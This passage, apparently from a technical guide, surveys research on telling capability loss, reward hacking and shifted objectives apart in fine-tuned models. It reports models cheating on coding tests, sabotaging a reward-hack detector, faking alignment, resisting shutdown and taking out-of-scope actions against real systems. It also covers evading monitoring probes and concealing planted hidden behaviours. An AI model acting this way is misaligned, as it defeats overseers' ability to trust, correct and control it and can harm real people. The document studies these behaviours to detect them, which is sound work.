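The researchers checked for lost skills on two of the facts, Brexit and Germany's legalisation of cannabis, with one training run for each dataset. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, every fine-tuned model scored within about a point of the starting model. On an instruction-following test, the models trained on deliberately wrong answers scored five to eight points below their matched controls, which had also dropped somewhat from the starting model. Lost knowledge therefore doesn't explain the misalignment.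 The weaker instruction following is a capability loss, but it seems an unlikely reason for a model to recommend harm when asked a simple question. With only two facts, we can't tell whether the models that lost more of this skill also became more misaligned.

Developers can use part of this method by asking about the same fact in an open question and then in a multiple-choice question. This can help show whether a model that gives false answers has lost the fact or retains it but has become more likely to say something else, which EMERGE left open. After training on wrong answers, the Qwen model repeated them in response to open questions but still gave the true option a higher probability in multiple-choice questions, and a model that does this has not lost the fact.

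All of this work used supervised training with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For a model trained by reinforcement learning, the more pressing question is what happens after it learns to cheat.

### When cheating spreads

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were exploitable. The model learned to cheat, and at around the same point it began to do worse on tests unrelated to scoring well on code. It stated malicious goals, cooperated with people who had harmful plans and pretended to be aligned. When asked to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it sometimes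 sabotaged the tool.

Sabotaging that tool earned no reward, so a goal of scoring well would not explain it. The model had learned something broader than that goal. Jose and Stastny's runs with deliberately broken tests showed similar generalization in a much smaller setting.

Two further results affect how a developer should test. Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chats but left much of the misbehaviour in agentic tasks, so testing only conversations would have suggested that the problem was gone. When the prompt during reinforcement learning described cheating as acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but most of the wider misbehaviour never appeared.

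Models that cheat at the same rate can therefore have very different dispositions. A developer who has confirmed an exploit still needs to test the model on unrelated tasks, and can't predict the result from the rate of cheating.

### From one exploit to an aim of scoring well

A model may also have learned to look for whatever scores well, which is broader than a single trick but narrower than general misbehaviour. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) tracks this process during training. It uses the name PRIME for the model's acquired ability to judge whether a solution really works, predict whether the grader will accept it and identify how to exploit any difference between the two.

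The main experiments used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and tests with three loopholes. A program could exit early, redefine equality so that every comparison succeeded, or change the test configuration. The prompts didn't mention any of these loopholes. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones.

At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions without their scores. They asked it whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Two judge models graded the replies. The model became able to answer the first question at about step 27, the second at about step 47, and the third at about step 103. It began hacking frequently at about step 164.

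The model's account of its own hacks also changed. At step 40, its reasoning treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. So the early exploits, unlike the late ones, look partly like mistakes about what the task required.

A high score on the three questions also predicted later hacking. Some checkpoints hacked less than 5% of the time but scored highly, and 20 steps later their average hack rate was 37%. Checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had low scores averaged only 25% after the same 20 steps.

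Beigi and colleagues copied the model at about step 180, when its hack rate was 40%, and continued training each copy with a different reward. When they closed two of the three loopholes, hacking moved to whichever one remained. Sixty steps later, that exploit appeared in 49% to 61% of solutions, depending on the loophole.

The researchers trained another copy on the complete tests, which served as the true reward. Its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, and its honest solutions recovered, but its score on the questions about exploits barely changed. After 80 steps, the researchers brought back the flawed tests, and frequent hacking returned in 22 steps, about 7.5 times faster than it had first appeared.

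A simpler explanation than a hidden aim is that the model still knew the tricks. The questions measure knowledge, and a careful human reviewer of test code would score highly on them without wanting to cheat. Fast relearning is also expected for any skill that training suppressed but did not erase, which is the basis of the retraining test for lost skills. The 164 steps at the start also included general practice at the task, which could have sped up the relearning. A fairer comparison would train a fresh copy on the complete tests for just as long, then switch it to the flawed ones.

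The model's move between loopholes has a similar explanation. By step 180 it had probably already tried all three exploits, and reinforcement strengthens whichever one still earns reward. Because training continued throughout, the experiment shows how quickly a model can adapt, but not what it would do with an unfamiliar grader without further training.

To find out whether the model now pursues something else, a developer has to freeze it and change the grader. The table gives rough predictions for a model that learned one trick in training. "Broad misbehaviour" means the kind of spread MacDiarmid and colleagues found.

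| Change, with no further training | Habit of using one trick | Aim of scoring well | Broad misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the old loophole and say so | Still tries the trick | Works honestly or looks for another flaw | Continues outside coding |
| Use a grader with an unfamiliar flaw | Misses the flaw | Finds the flaw and uses it | Could go either way |
| Explain that the grader now penalises tricks | Still tries the trick | Works honestly | Continues outside coding |
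| Give an unscored task with a chance to do harm | Behaves normally | Mostly behaves normally | Does harm |

The row for the unfamiliar grader is the most useful, but it needs a capability check, because a model might miss a flaw in the grader either by not looking for it or by being unable to find it. The developer can ask the model, in a separate conversation, to review the grader for weaknesses. If the model finds the flaw there but ignores it when solving tasks, the reason isn't a lack of ability.

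A habit of exploiting one flaw has become a general objective when an aim predicts the model's behaviour better than the original trick does. For example, a model that learned to pass tests by making the program exit early might use a different exploit against a new grader, and do honest work when only honest work scores. The aim of writing whatever passes explains both behaviours better than the early-exit trick does. The behaviour still counts as proxy exploitation here while it earns the training reward. It also counts as an objective shift once the model pursues scores that played no part in its training, for example by writing code to impress a reviewer whom the user merely mentioned.

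PRIME also tracked broader misbehaviour. Across saved checkpoints, scores on the questions about exploits explained 77% of the variation in misalignment on Betley and colleagues' questions, and the scores rose about 45 steps before misalignment did. This makes the score a useful warning sign but doesn't establish that one causes the other, because both increase over training, as would almost anything else the model was learning. Training a copy of the model without loopholes and measuring its misalignment at the same steps would help show how much of the rise in misalignment came from training in general.

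### Changing one circumstance at a time

A pattern of behaviour can have explanations other than an aim, and the surest way to decide between them is to vary the situation in small steps. A dispute about whether models resist being shut down shows how much these variations can change the interpretation.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, it warned them that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script, and OpenAI's o3 sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The sabotage looked like a drive for self-preservation.

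Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind built a similar environment, varied the instructions given to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran 1,000 episodes of each version. They counted the model as complying only if its next action was to ask for the next problem, so even a quick look at the files counted as non-compliance.

| What the model was told, or what changed | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
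| A shutdown may come, and the model should allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the task is finished | 100% |

The last two rows are the most informative. A drive to survive should be strongest when the model faces replacement, and it should not disappear once the assigned task is finished. Both results are what we would expect from a drive to finish the task. The model's reasoning also suggests this explanation. In 89% of the episodes where it failed to comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning considered whether getting round the shutdown was part of the puzzle. The clearer instructions also stopped o3 and the smaller o4-mini from resisting, in 500 episodes of each version.

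The instructions that gave shutdown priority also told the model to keep requesting the next problem, because it had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from correcting this misunderstanding rather than from giving shutdown priority. Testing the two instructions separately would have shown how much.

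Palisade's follow-up also tried clearer wording and moved the instruction between the system prompt and the user's message. These changes reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. The DeepMind researchers then tried Palisade's wording in their own environment, where it worked less well than theirs. In later tests, Palisade reported that newer models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism even when explicitly told not to interfere. Models obeyed less often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, although developers generally expect the system prompt to carry more authority.

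The two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Both found that wording matters a great deal. The DeepMind researchers accepted that a mild preference for survival could remain, but argued that an environment this sensitive to wording can't measure it.

Critics raised a better objection, that a model's obedience to an instruction doesn't show it lacks a motive to act otherwise. A model might resist shutdown because resisting helps with its task, and comply only because it prioritizes explicit orders. That would matter for safety, since developers can't list every harmful shortcut in advance. The critics predicted that a general instruction to respect the user's intentions would not be enough, and that the prompt would have to mention shutdown specifically. This is easy to test, and a fine-tuned model's response to the general instruction is more informative than its response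 to a prohibition written for one behavior.

Neither group compared a model before and after fine-tuning. A developer who wants to know whether training created the drive should run every version of the test on both checkpoints, including a version with no assigned task. If the fine-tuned model resists shutdown when it has nothing to finish, but its starting checkpoint doesn't, unclear priorities are no longer a good explanation.

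### Mistaken belief or disregard of evidence

A model can also misbehave because it is wrong about its situation. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had acted against real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after prompts told them they were in a simulation. Anthropic attributed this to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. In September it largely withdrew that explanation. It acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and judged that Claude Mythos 5 in particular had disregarded evidence.

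The September assessment first checked whether Mythos 5 could have read the evidence correctly. Separate copies of the model saw each piece of output from the incident on its own and judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1% of the evidence that way. It could recognise a real system, but something about the context kept it from doing so.

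Next, the investigators edited the record of the incident at the point just before a harmful decision and let the model continue. If a false belief had caused the behaviour, correcting that belief should have stopped it.

| Edit to the record | Result |
|---|---|
| Added realistic evidence of a live system | The model said more often that the system might be real (from about 11% to 88%), but acted about as often as before |
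| Added one line stating outright that the system was live | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way |
| Added a reminder of what was in scope, as the latest message | It stopped in 90% of runs |
| Added the same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of runs |

The first row is strong evidence against a simple mistake, because the model's statements changed while its actions hardly did. The reminders suggest that a few turns of the model's own activity were enough to weaken the effect of an instruction it would otherwise have obeyed. All these runs started partway through the record, so some of the persistence may come from the model continuing what it had already begun.

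The same method gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission. When the investigators added clues that it lacked permission, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic still considered it reckless for not checking.

Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In AISI's own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues edited the summary the model used to remember its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements that the person affected was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. After about four of these edits, the model usually answered, when asked,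 that going ahead would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still went ahead in every run. Adding a section that explicitly forbade the action stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

These results look worse than Anthropic's, where a single plain statement was enough to stop the original plan. The difference may be due to where the information appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, while AISI put its edits in a summary of past work, and Anthropic's reminders became much less effective after only three turns. Developers should therefore vary where a correction appears as well as what it contains.

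Järviniemi and colleagues also examined which conclusion the model's errors supported. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the person was real. One was that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed that its owner was an AI. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the person was simulated, which would allow the task to continue. If poor reasoning alone had caused the errors, some should have supported the conclusion that the person was real. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause.

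The gap between a model's words and actions is a less reliable measure, because it depends on the question asked. Six of the seven models in this experiment often went ahead in circumstances where they said this would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap was clear in just three models. Answers to Anthropic's follow-up questions also varied with the wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question included a promise to keep the answer private.

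Both organisations think the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it finish its task, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the task. That is closer to giving task completion too much weight than to pursuing an unrelated goal. They are less sure of the cause. AISI suspects training that favours completing tasks, but had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic found biased reasoning in records from reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, which is some evidence that the reward didn't directly cause it.

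XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 took the most serious unsanctioned step in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. In its September assessment, Anthropic had found a smaller improvement in its own simulation, from roughly 80% to 30%. Anthropic credited changes in training, and found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a separate test.

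Järviniemi and colleagues aren't convinced that training made the models better behaved in general. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often, and models that suspect such a test generally misbehave less. Anthropic's training result comes from an intervention, so it is better evidence than a comparison of released models. But Anthropic measured success with a test, so the objection still applies unless the models were equally likely to suspect a test before and after the training.

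Suspicion can also make a model act worse in a test than it would in real use, if the model decides that nothing is at stake. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

The developer should count how often each checkpoint's reasoning mentions a possible test, and at the end of some runs ask the model directly whether it thought it was being tested. If a repair halves the harmful behaviour but doubles how often the model suspects a test, the developer can't yet say that the objective has changed back. Tasks copied from ordinary use, with real files and no sign of a test, are harder to build, but their results are much easier to interpret.

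## Looking for evidence inside the model

A model may behave better than usual when it detects signs of a test, or give wrong answers while still encoding the right ones. A developer who has the model's weights can look for signs of either in its *activations*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. In one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, each of the 48 layers produces 5,120 numbers per token.

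### What a linear probe can measure

A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to read some property from these numbers. The usual kind is linear:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $w$ is an equally long list of weights, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for examples that have the property and close to 0 for the rest. The language model doesn't change. For example, if the layer had only two activations, with $h = (1.5, 0.5)$, $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$, the sum would be $3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$ and $p$ would be about 0.82.

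A developer who suspects capability loss can use a probe to help check whether the model still represents the right answer. The developer gives the model true and false statements and trains the probe to tell them apart. Using a truth probe, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that models misbehaved more if they still represented a denied fact as true.

To look for evidence of proxy exploitation, a developer can test whether the model represents that a solution would pass the grader but fail the task. This takes two probes, one for whether the solution works and one for whether the grader will accept it. Beigi and colleagues trained such probes on a fixed set of solutions. The examples should include working solutions that the grader rejects and broken ones that it accepts. Otherwise the two labels will almost always match, and both probes may learn the same thing.

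To check for objective shift, a developer can use a probe to measure whether a trait such as hostility has grown stronger since the starting checkpoint. The developer runs the checkpoint and the fine-tuned model on the same text and compares their average probe scores.

### From one checkpoint to the other

Suppose a model starts giving wrong answers about medicines after fine-tuning. The developer trains a truth probe on the starting checkpoint, then applies it unchanged to the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning may have moved the information without erasing it, so the developer also trains a new probe on the fine-tuned model.

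| Old probe on the fine-tuned model | New probe on the fine-tuned model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The information is still there in much the same form |
| Fails | Works | Fine-tuning moved the information, or the new probe relies on some other difference between the examples |
| Fails | Fails | A linear probe can't read the information at this layer; the model may have lost it or may store it differently |

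A probe's accuracy on its training examples means very little. With 5,120 activations per example, a linear probe can almost always separate 1,000 examples perfectly, whatever their labels. The developer should test it on new statements, including some from other domains. A truth probe trained on statements about medicines that also works on geography is less likely to depend on medical vocabulary.

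Another check is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, which should then do no better than chance on new examples. If it does better, the test set probably contains near-copies of training examples. This check works only if copies of the same statement keep the same shuffled label. A model fine-tuned on correct answers is a useful matched control. If the old probe fails equally badly on that model, the fine-tuning probably moved the activations in a way unrelated to the wrong answers.

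Answer length can also distort a probe's results. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that simple probes for reward hacking were very sensitive to length, and that models easily evaded them as answers grew longer during training.

Even a good truth probe shows only that the model distinguishes a true statement from a false one when it reads them. It can be harder for the model to produce the true statement or use it in a long argument. Prompting and brief retraining test a skill more directly, so a probe is most useful when those methods fail and the developer wants to know whether any of the skill is left to recover.

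### Probes for reward hacking

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as it wrote code. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems, some with tests the model could edit and others with read-only tests. Another language model labelled most of the attempts for shortcuts such as changing a test or storing the expected outputs.

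They measured each probe by its AUC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen shortcut higher than a randomly chosen honest attempt. Random guessing gives 0.5. They only compared attempts at the same problem, because a probe could otherwise do well just by recognising which problems are easy to cheat on.

The detectors' performance depended heavily on how reward hacking was labelled. A natural label counts only shortcuts that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. When the model could edit the tests, detectors trained with this label found successful exploits well, but their AUC for shortcut attempts in general was between 0.133 and 0.650. Several gave shortcuts lower scores than honest work. Only 294 of the 11,003 shortcuts in that part of the training data had succeeded, so the labels grouped nearly all the others with honest attempts. Detectors trained to recognise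 attempts, whether or not they succeeded, had AUCs between 0.946 and 0.998.

A developer diagnosing a finished model may not need activations for this. The best probe using only activations from when the model wrote the code had an AUC of 0.987. A classifier using 22 simple features of the finished files, with no access to the model, reached 0.985, and combining the two gave 0.997. Activations helped more when the tests were read-only (0.997 against 0.973 for the files). They also allowed detection before the model had finished, with an AUC of 0.949 three-quarters of the way through its last turn.

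The prompts told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary, and the read-only version explicitly allowed it to print the expected outputs. Without that permission, the model cheated in about 1% of attempts. The honest attempts came from the same prompts, so the wording alone can't explain the probes' success. But cheating with permission may look different inside a model from cheating it learned against its instructions.

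Jiang and colleagues also used a probe as a penalty in reinforcement learning. With a strong penalty, cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%, and the probe still detected shortcuts. A detector that used only the words in the files did much worse as a penalty, and its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.14 as the model learned shortcuts the detector missed. A developer who trains against a probe should keep a second probe out of training, for the same reason as holding back the true reward.

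### Why readable information need not be used

Activations contain a lot of information about the text a model is processing, and much of it may not affect the behaviour in question. A probe might find the right answer in layer 20 even though later layers never use it. Gupta and colleagues warn that probes and other tools for finding features may pick up statistical regularities that play no part in the model's computation.

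Testing for cause requires changing the activations and seeing what the model does. *Steering* adds a multiple of some direction $v$. *Ablation* removes whatever part of the activations lies along it:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v \qquad\qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (\hat{v}^\top h)\,\hat{v}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the steering strength, and $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. If $h = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{v} = (1, 0)$, ablation leaves $(0, 4)$.

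If steering the starting checkpoint along a direction produces the bad behaviour, and ablating that direction in the fine-tuned model stops it, the direction is probably part of the cause. The developer should repeat both tests with a random direction of the same size and check that the model still writes sensibly, because a large enough push in almost any direction will damage it. Gupta and colleagues cite a study by Arditi and colleagues in which ablating a single direction stopped several models refusing harmful requests, while their scores on general benchmarks stayed close to normal.

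The direction that best predicts a behaviour is not always the one that best changes it. A probe can therefore remain a useful detector even if steering along its weights fails to change the behaviour, but the developer then has less reason to think that this direction causes it.

One common way to get a direction is to subtract averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

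Lambert describes how Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used this method to build *persona vectors* from only a description of a trait. A developer can measure the change along the vector since the starting checkpoint as $\hat{v}^\top(\bar{h}_{\text{after}} - \bar{h}_{\text{before}})$, or steer the model with a negative $\alpha$ to suppress the trait. The vector contains every average difference between the two groups of answers, so if the sycophantic answers are also more cheerful, it will partly measure cheerfulness.

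### OpenAI's persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a *sparse autoencoder* without choosing a trait in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active for any one token.

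In "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment", Wang et al. (2025) ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice or insecure code, and ranked the model's internal features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed such answers.

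The rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models in the main experiments from the aligned ones, but this test was easier because some of those models had been used to select the feature. The results on mixed data are more impressive. When 5% of the training answers were bad, the feature had already risen noticeably while the measured misalignment rate was still 0%. Misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health answers, or 75% of the code, were bad.

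The feature also became more active in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but did worse on tests of deception, sabotage of oversight and inventing facts, so the feature reflected a change that the main test missed. It doesn't fully explain the change, though. Steering towards it made sabotage and invented facts more common but didn't increase what Wang and colleagues call "tool deception". Steering towards a different feature, most active on conversations in which one character lies to another, did increase it.

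Wang and colleagues' experiments with human-written training data are especially useful for telling these failures apart. After only 5 to 10 steps of supervised training on ordinary answers or code, GPT-4o could score fairly high for misalignment. But its answers were also becoming incoherent, harmless datasets did nearly as much damage as bad ones, and the toxic persona feature barely changed. Among checkpoints with little incoherence, misalignment was below 1%. The researchers conclude that this was probably not the usual emergent misalignment. Someone who saw only the misalignment scores could have mistaken a partly broken model for one with a changed disposition.

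Still, low activation of this feature doesn't rule out an objective shift. Wang and colleagues selected it for its link to one kind of misbehaviour, which they already knew how to produce and detect. They found that the most relevant features also stood out when they compared activations on the training data alone, without prompts designed to bring out misalignment. But they don't know whether this search would work for a behaviour that nobody has identified yet.

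### Comparing activations on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried to work out what a model had been trained on without seeing the training data. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of web text and averaged the difference at each of the first five token positions:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right)$$

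Even on unrelated text, this average, $\bar{\delta}_j$, contained clear traces of the training. It would have been close to zero if fine-tuning had affected only its own subject. One model had learned false facts about baking. When the researchers steered it along $\bar{\delta}_j$, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about baking a cake.

An AI agent received these activation results and could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent without the activation results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. In three of the six models with emergent misalignment, the activation results alone were enough to reveal bad training data or odd behaviour.

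Ablating the average difference made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training data. Two of the three models tested got better at predicting unrelated text, so the traces seem to be a kind of overfitting to a narrow subject. Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces considerably, and when half the data was ordinary text, the agents could no longer reliably identify what the models had been trained on. Broad training for chat left little or no trace. Reinforcement learning on varied tasks may therefore leave no trace this method can detect, so finding none after such a run is weak evidence that the model is unchanged.

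A *crosscoder* allows a more detailed comparison by fitting one dictionary of features to both models at once. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, applied it to Qwen models that they had trained on the same data by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning. Each feature has one vector for rebuilding the original model's activations and another for the tuned model's. The relative size of the two shows which model the feature belongs to:

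$$\text{NRN} = \frac{\|W_{\text{tuned}}\|_1}{\|W_{\text{original}}\|_1 + \|W_{\text{tuned}}\|_1}$$

A value of 0.5 means that both models share the feature equally, and a value near 1 means that the feature is specific to the tuned model. Supervised training quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning mostly preserved the original ones, which fits the earlier evidence that it causes less forgetting. But most features were close to 0.5 under both methods, even though a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a test of common-sense questions fell from 77.6 to 30.1 after supervised training and only to 76.1 after reinforcement learning. A large overlap in features therefore doesn't guarantee that a skill still works.

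Shi and colleagues also looked at questions that only the model trained by reinforcement learning got right, and found features that were more active in that model than in the original. Disabling those features made the trained model worse, and amplifying them made the original better. A developer studying a lost skill could instead find features that weakened on questions the fine-tuned model now gets wrong, and amplify them. If this improves the model's answers on new questions and amplifying random features doesn't, the model probably still has much of the skill.

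### Searching for an objective that someone planted

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model, then ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model trained to exploit rewards and conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. The teams had several kinds of tools, so the result doesn't show how much looking inside the model contributed.

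AuditBench was designed to measure this. It contains 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or storing the answers to test cases. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of Haiku's ten final guesses was right.

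| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with another model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to activations. Tools that used activations helped on some of the easier models, raising the average success rate there from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most thoroughly against confessing, these tools made the agent perform slightly worse. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those false leads.

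Sometimes the agent had the evidence and didn't use it. For the model that stored test answers, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming problems. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and never checked whether the model was storing answers. A more capable agent or an experienced programmer might well have done better.

The agent also had no starting checkpoint to compare with, whereas a developer diagnosing fine-tuning usually has one. On the other hand, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that researchers plant these behaviours by narrow fine-tuning, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefits carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Minder and colleagues' results give good reason for that doubt.

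### Deception probes that flag honest text

Gupta and colleagues tested two probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One was trained on paired instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the other on role-played characters with a reason to lie. The team applied both probes to answers that were false or repeated a lie but weren't meant to fool anyone.

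In one case, the model played an actor rehearsing the part of a student with a made-up excuse, and it recited the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." Both probes usually flagged recitals like this as deceptive, along with sarcasm and answers in a game where every answer had to be wrong. Their false alarm rates on these tasks were between 87% and 100%. The rates were below 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a lie, or spoke as a visitor from another planet. When it played a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, one probe's rate was 4% and the other's was 96%.

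These probes seem to respond to falsehood, role-play or the subject of deception rather than specifically to an intention to deceive. The results cover two probes on one model, so they don't show that every deception probe has this problem. Gupta and colleagues also used one of the probes on complete answers, although it was trained on unfinished sentences.

Comparing a deception probe's scores on two checkpoints can still mislead if fine-tuning changes the model's style. Several of the ten features that Wang and colleagues found concern sarcasm, and models trained on obviously bad advice activated some of them strongly. A probe that mistakes sarcasm for deception would probably give such a model a higher score even if the model were no more inclined to deceive than before. Before relying on a probe, a developer should test it on honest sarcasm, fiction and recited lies from both checkpoints.

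### Removing misalignment or removing a character

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), published in July by an independent researcher, reports the most direct causal test of a persona so far. The test started with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had no harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations came from the description of the speaker.

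Nadaf summarised these differences as four directions for each of four subjects, including medicine and code. The sets of directions overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with about 0.0008 for random sets, so the reckless speaker looked similar inside the model whatever the subject. Nadaf then removed or added the shared directions.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
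| The same, with the persona directions removed throughout training | 0.0% |
| The same, with random directions removed throughout training | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, with the persona directions added | Up to 45.4% |

Misalignment fell by about 36% (interval 17% to 52%) when the directions were removed only after training. The directions therefore seem to matter more for forming the disposition than for expressing it later, although removing them may work less well after training.

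The intervention that prevented misalignment also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice on its training subject. Its score for bad advice fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf points out that this isn't an independent finding, because both measures come from the same judge's alignment ratings. Anything that makes all the answers look better will also lower the score for bad advice.

A larger problem is that the model may have lost the ability to represent a reckless character at all. Nadaf couldn't tell whether this had happened or the misalignment had been removed, and didn't test the model's general skills or its ability to portray such a character. A related experiment suggests the worry is justified. When Nadaf stopped training from changing a set of weights linked to misalignment, misalignment fell slightly, but the model's score for portraying a bad character on request fell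 from 9.31 to 3.50. Blocking changes to a random set of the same size gave a score of 9.56.

After an intervention stops a model from giving reckless financial advice, a developer could test whether the model has also lost the ability to produce such advice by asking it to write a story with a reckless financial adviser. If it writes the character convincingly but still gives real users careful advice, the intervention has changed its disposition and left the ability intact. If it can't write the character, the intervention may have removed the ability instead of correcting the objective.

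A model can also represent the same trait along more than one internal direction. Nadaf cites Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who found that when training penalised a trait's direction, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. So if a repair targeted one direction, a low reading along that direction is weak evidence that the trait is gone.

### Where internal evidence helps most

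Internal evidence is most useful for diagnosing an objective shift, which behavioural tests are most likely to miss. The toxic persona feature rose before any misbehaviour appeared in the main test, and it helped distinguish misaligned models from incoherent ones. For proxy exploitation, the finished files and reward records usually provide evidence that is nearly as good and easier to obtain. For capability loss, a probe can show that some knowledge remains, but the developer still has to find out whether the model can use it.

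Support for using internal evidence to detect changed objectives still comes mostly from studies of narrow supervised fine-tuning, which leaves unusually clear traces, and of misbehaviour that researchers already knew about. For a model trained by reinforcement learning on varied tasks, a rise in a worrying feature is a good reason to write new behavioural tests for that trait, but it isn't enough to diagnose a changed objective. The absence of a rise is only weak evidence that the objective is unchanged.

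## Reaching a diagnosis and checking it with a repair

No single test is enough for a diagnosis, so a developer has to combine several. The order matters because some tests take minutes and others take days of training.

*Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (Breese and Heckerman, 2013) gives a rule for ordering checks on a faulty device such as a printer. If each fault has probability $p$ and checking for it costs $C$, then checking the faults in decreasing order of $p/C$ minimizes the expected cost. The rule assumes that the device has exactly one fault and that each check gives a clear answer.

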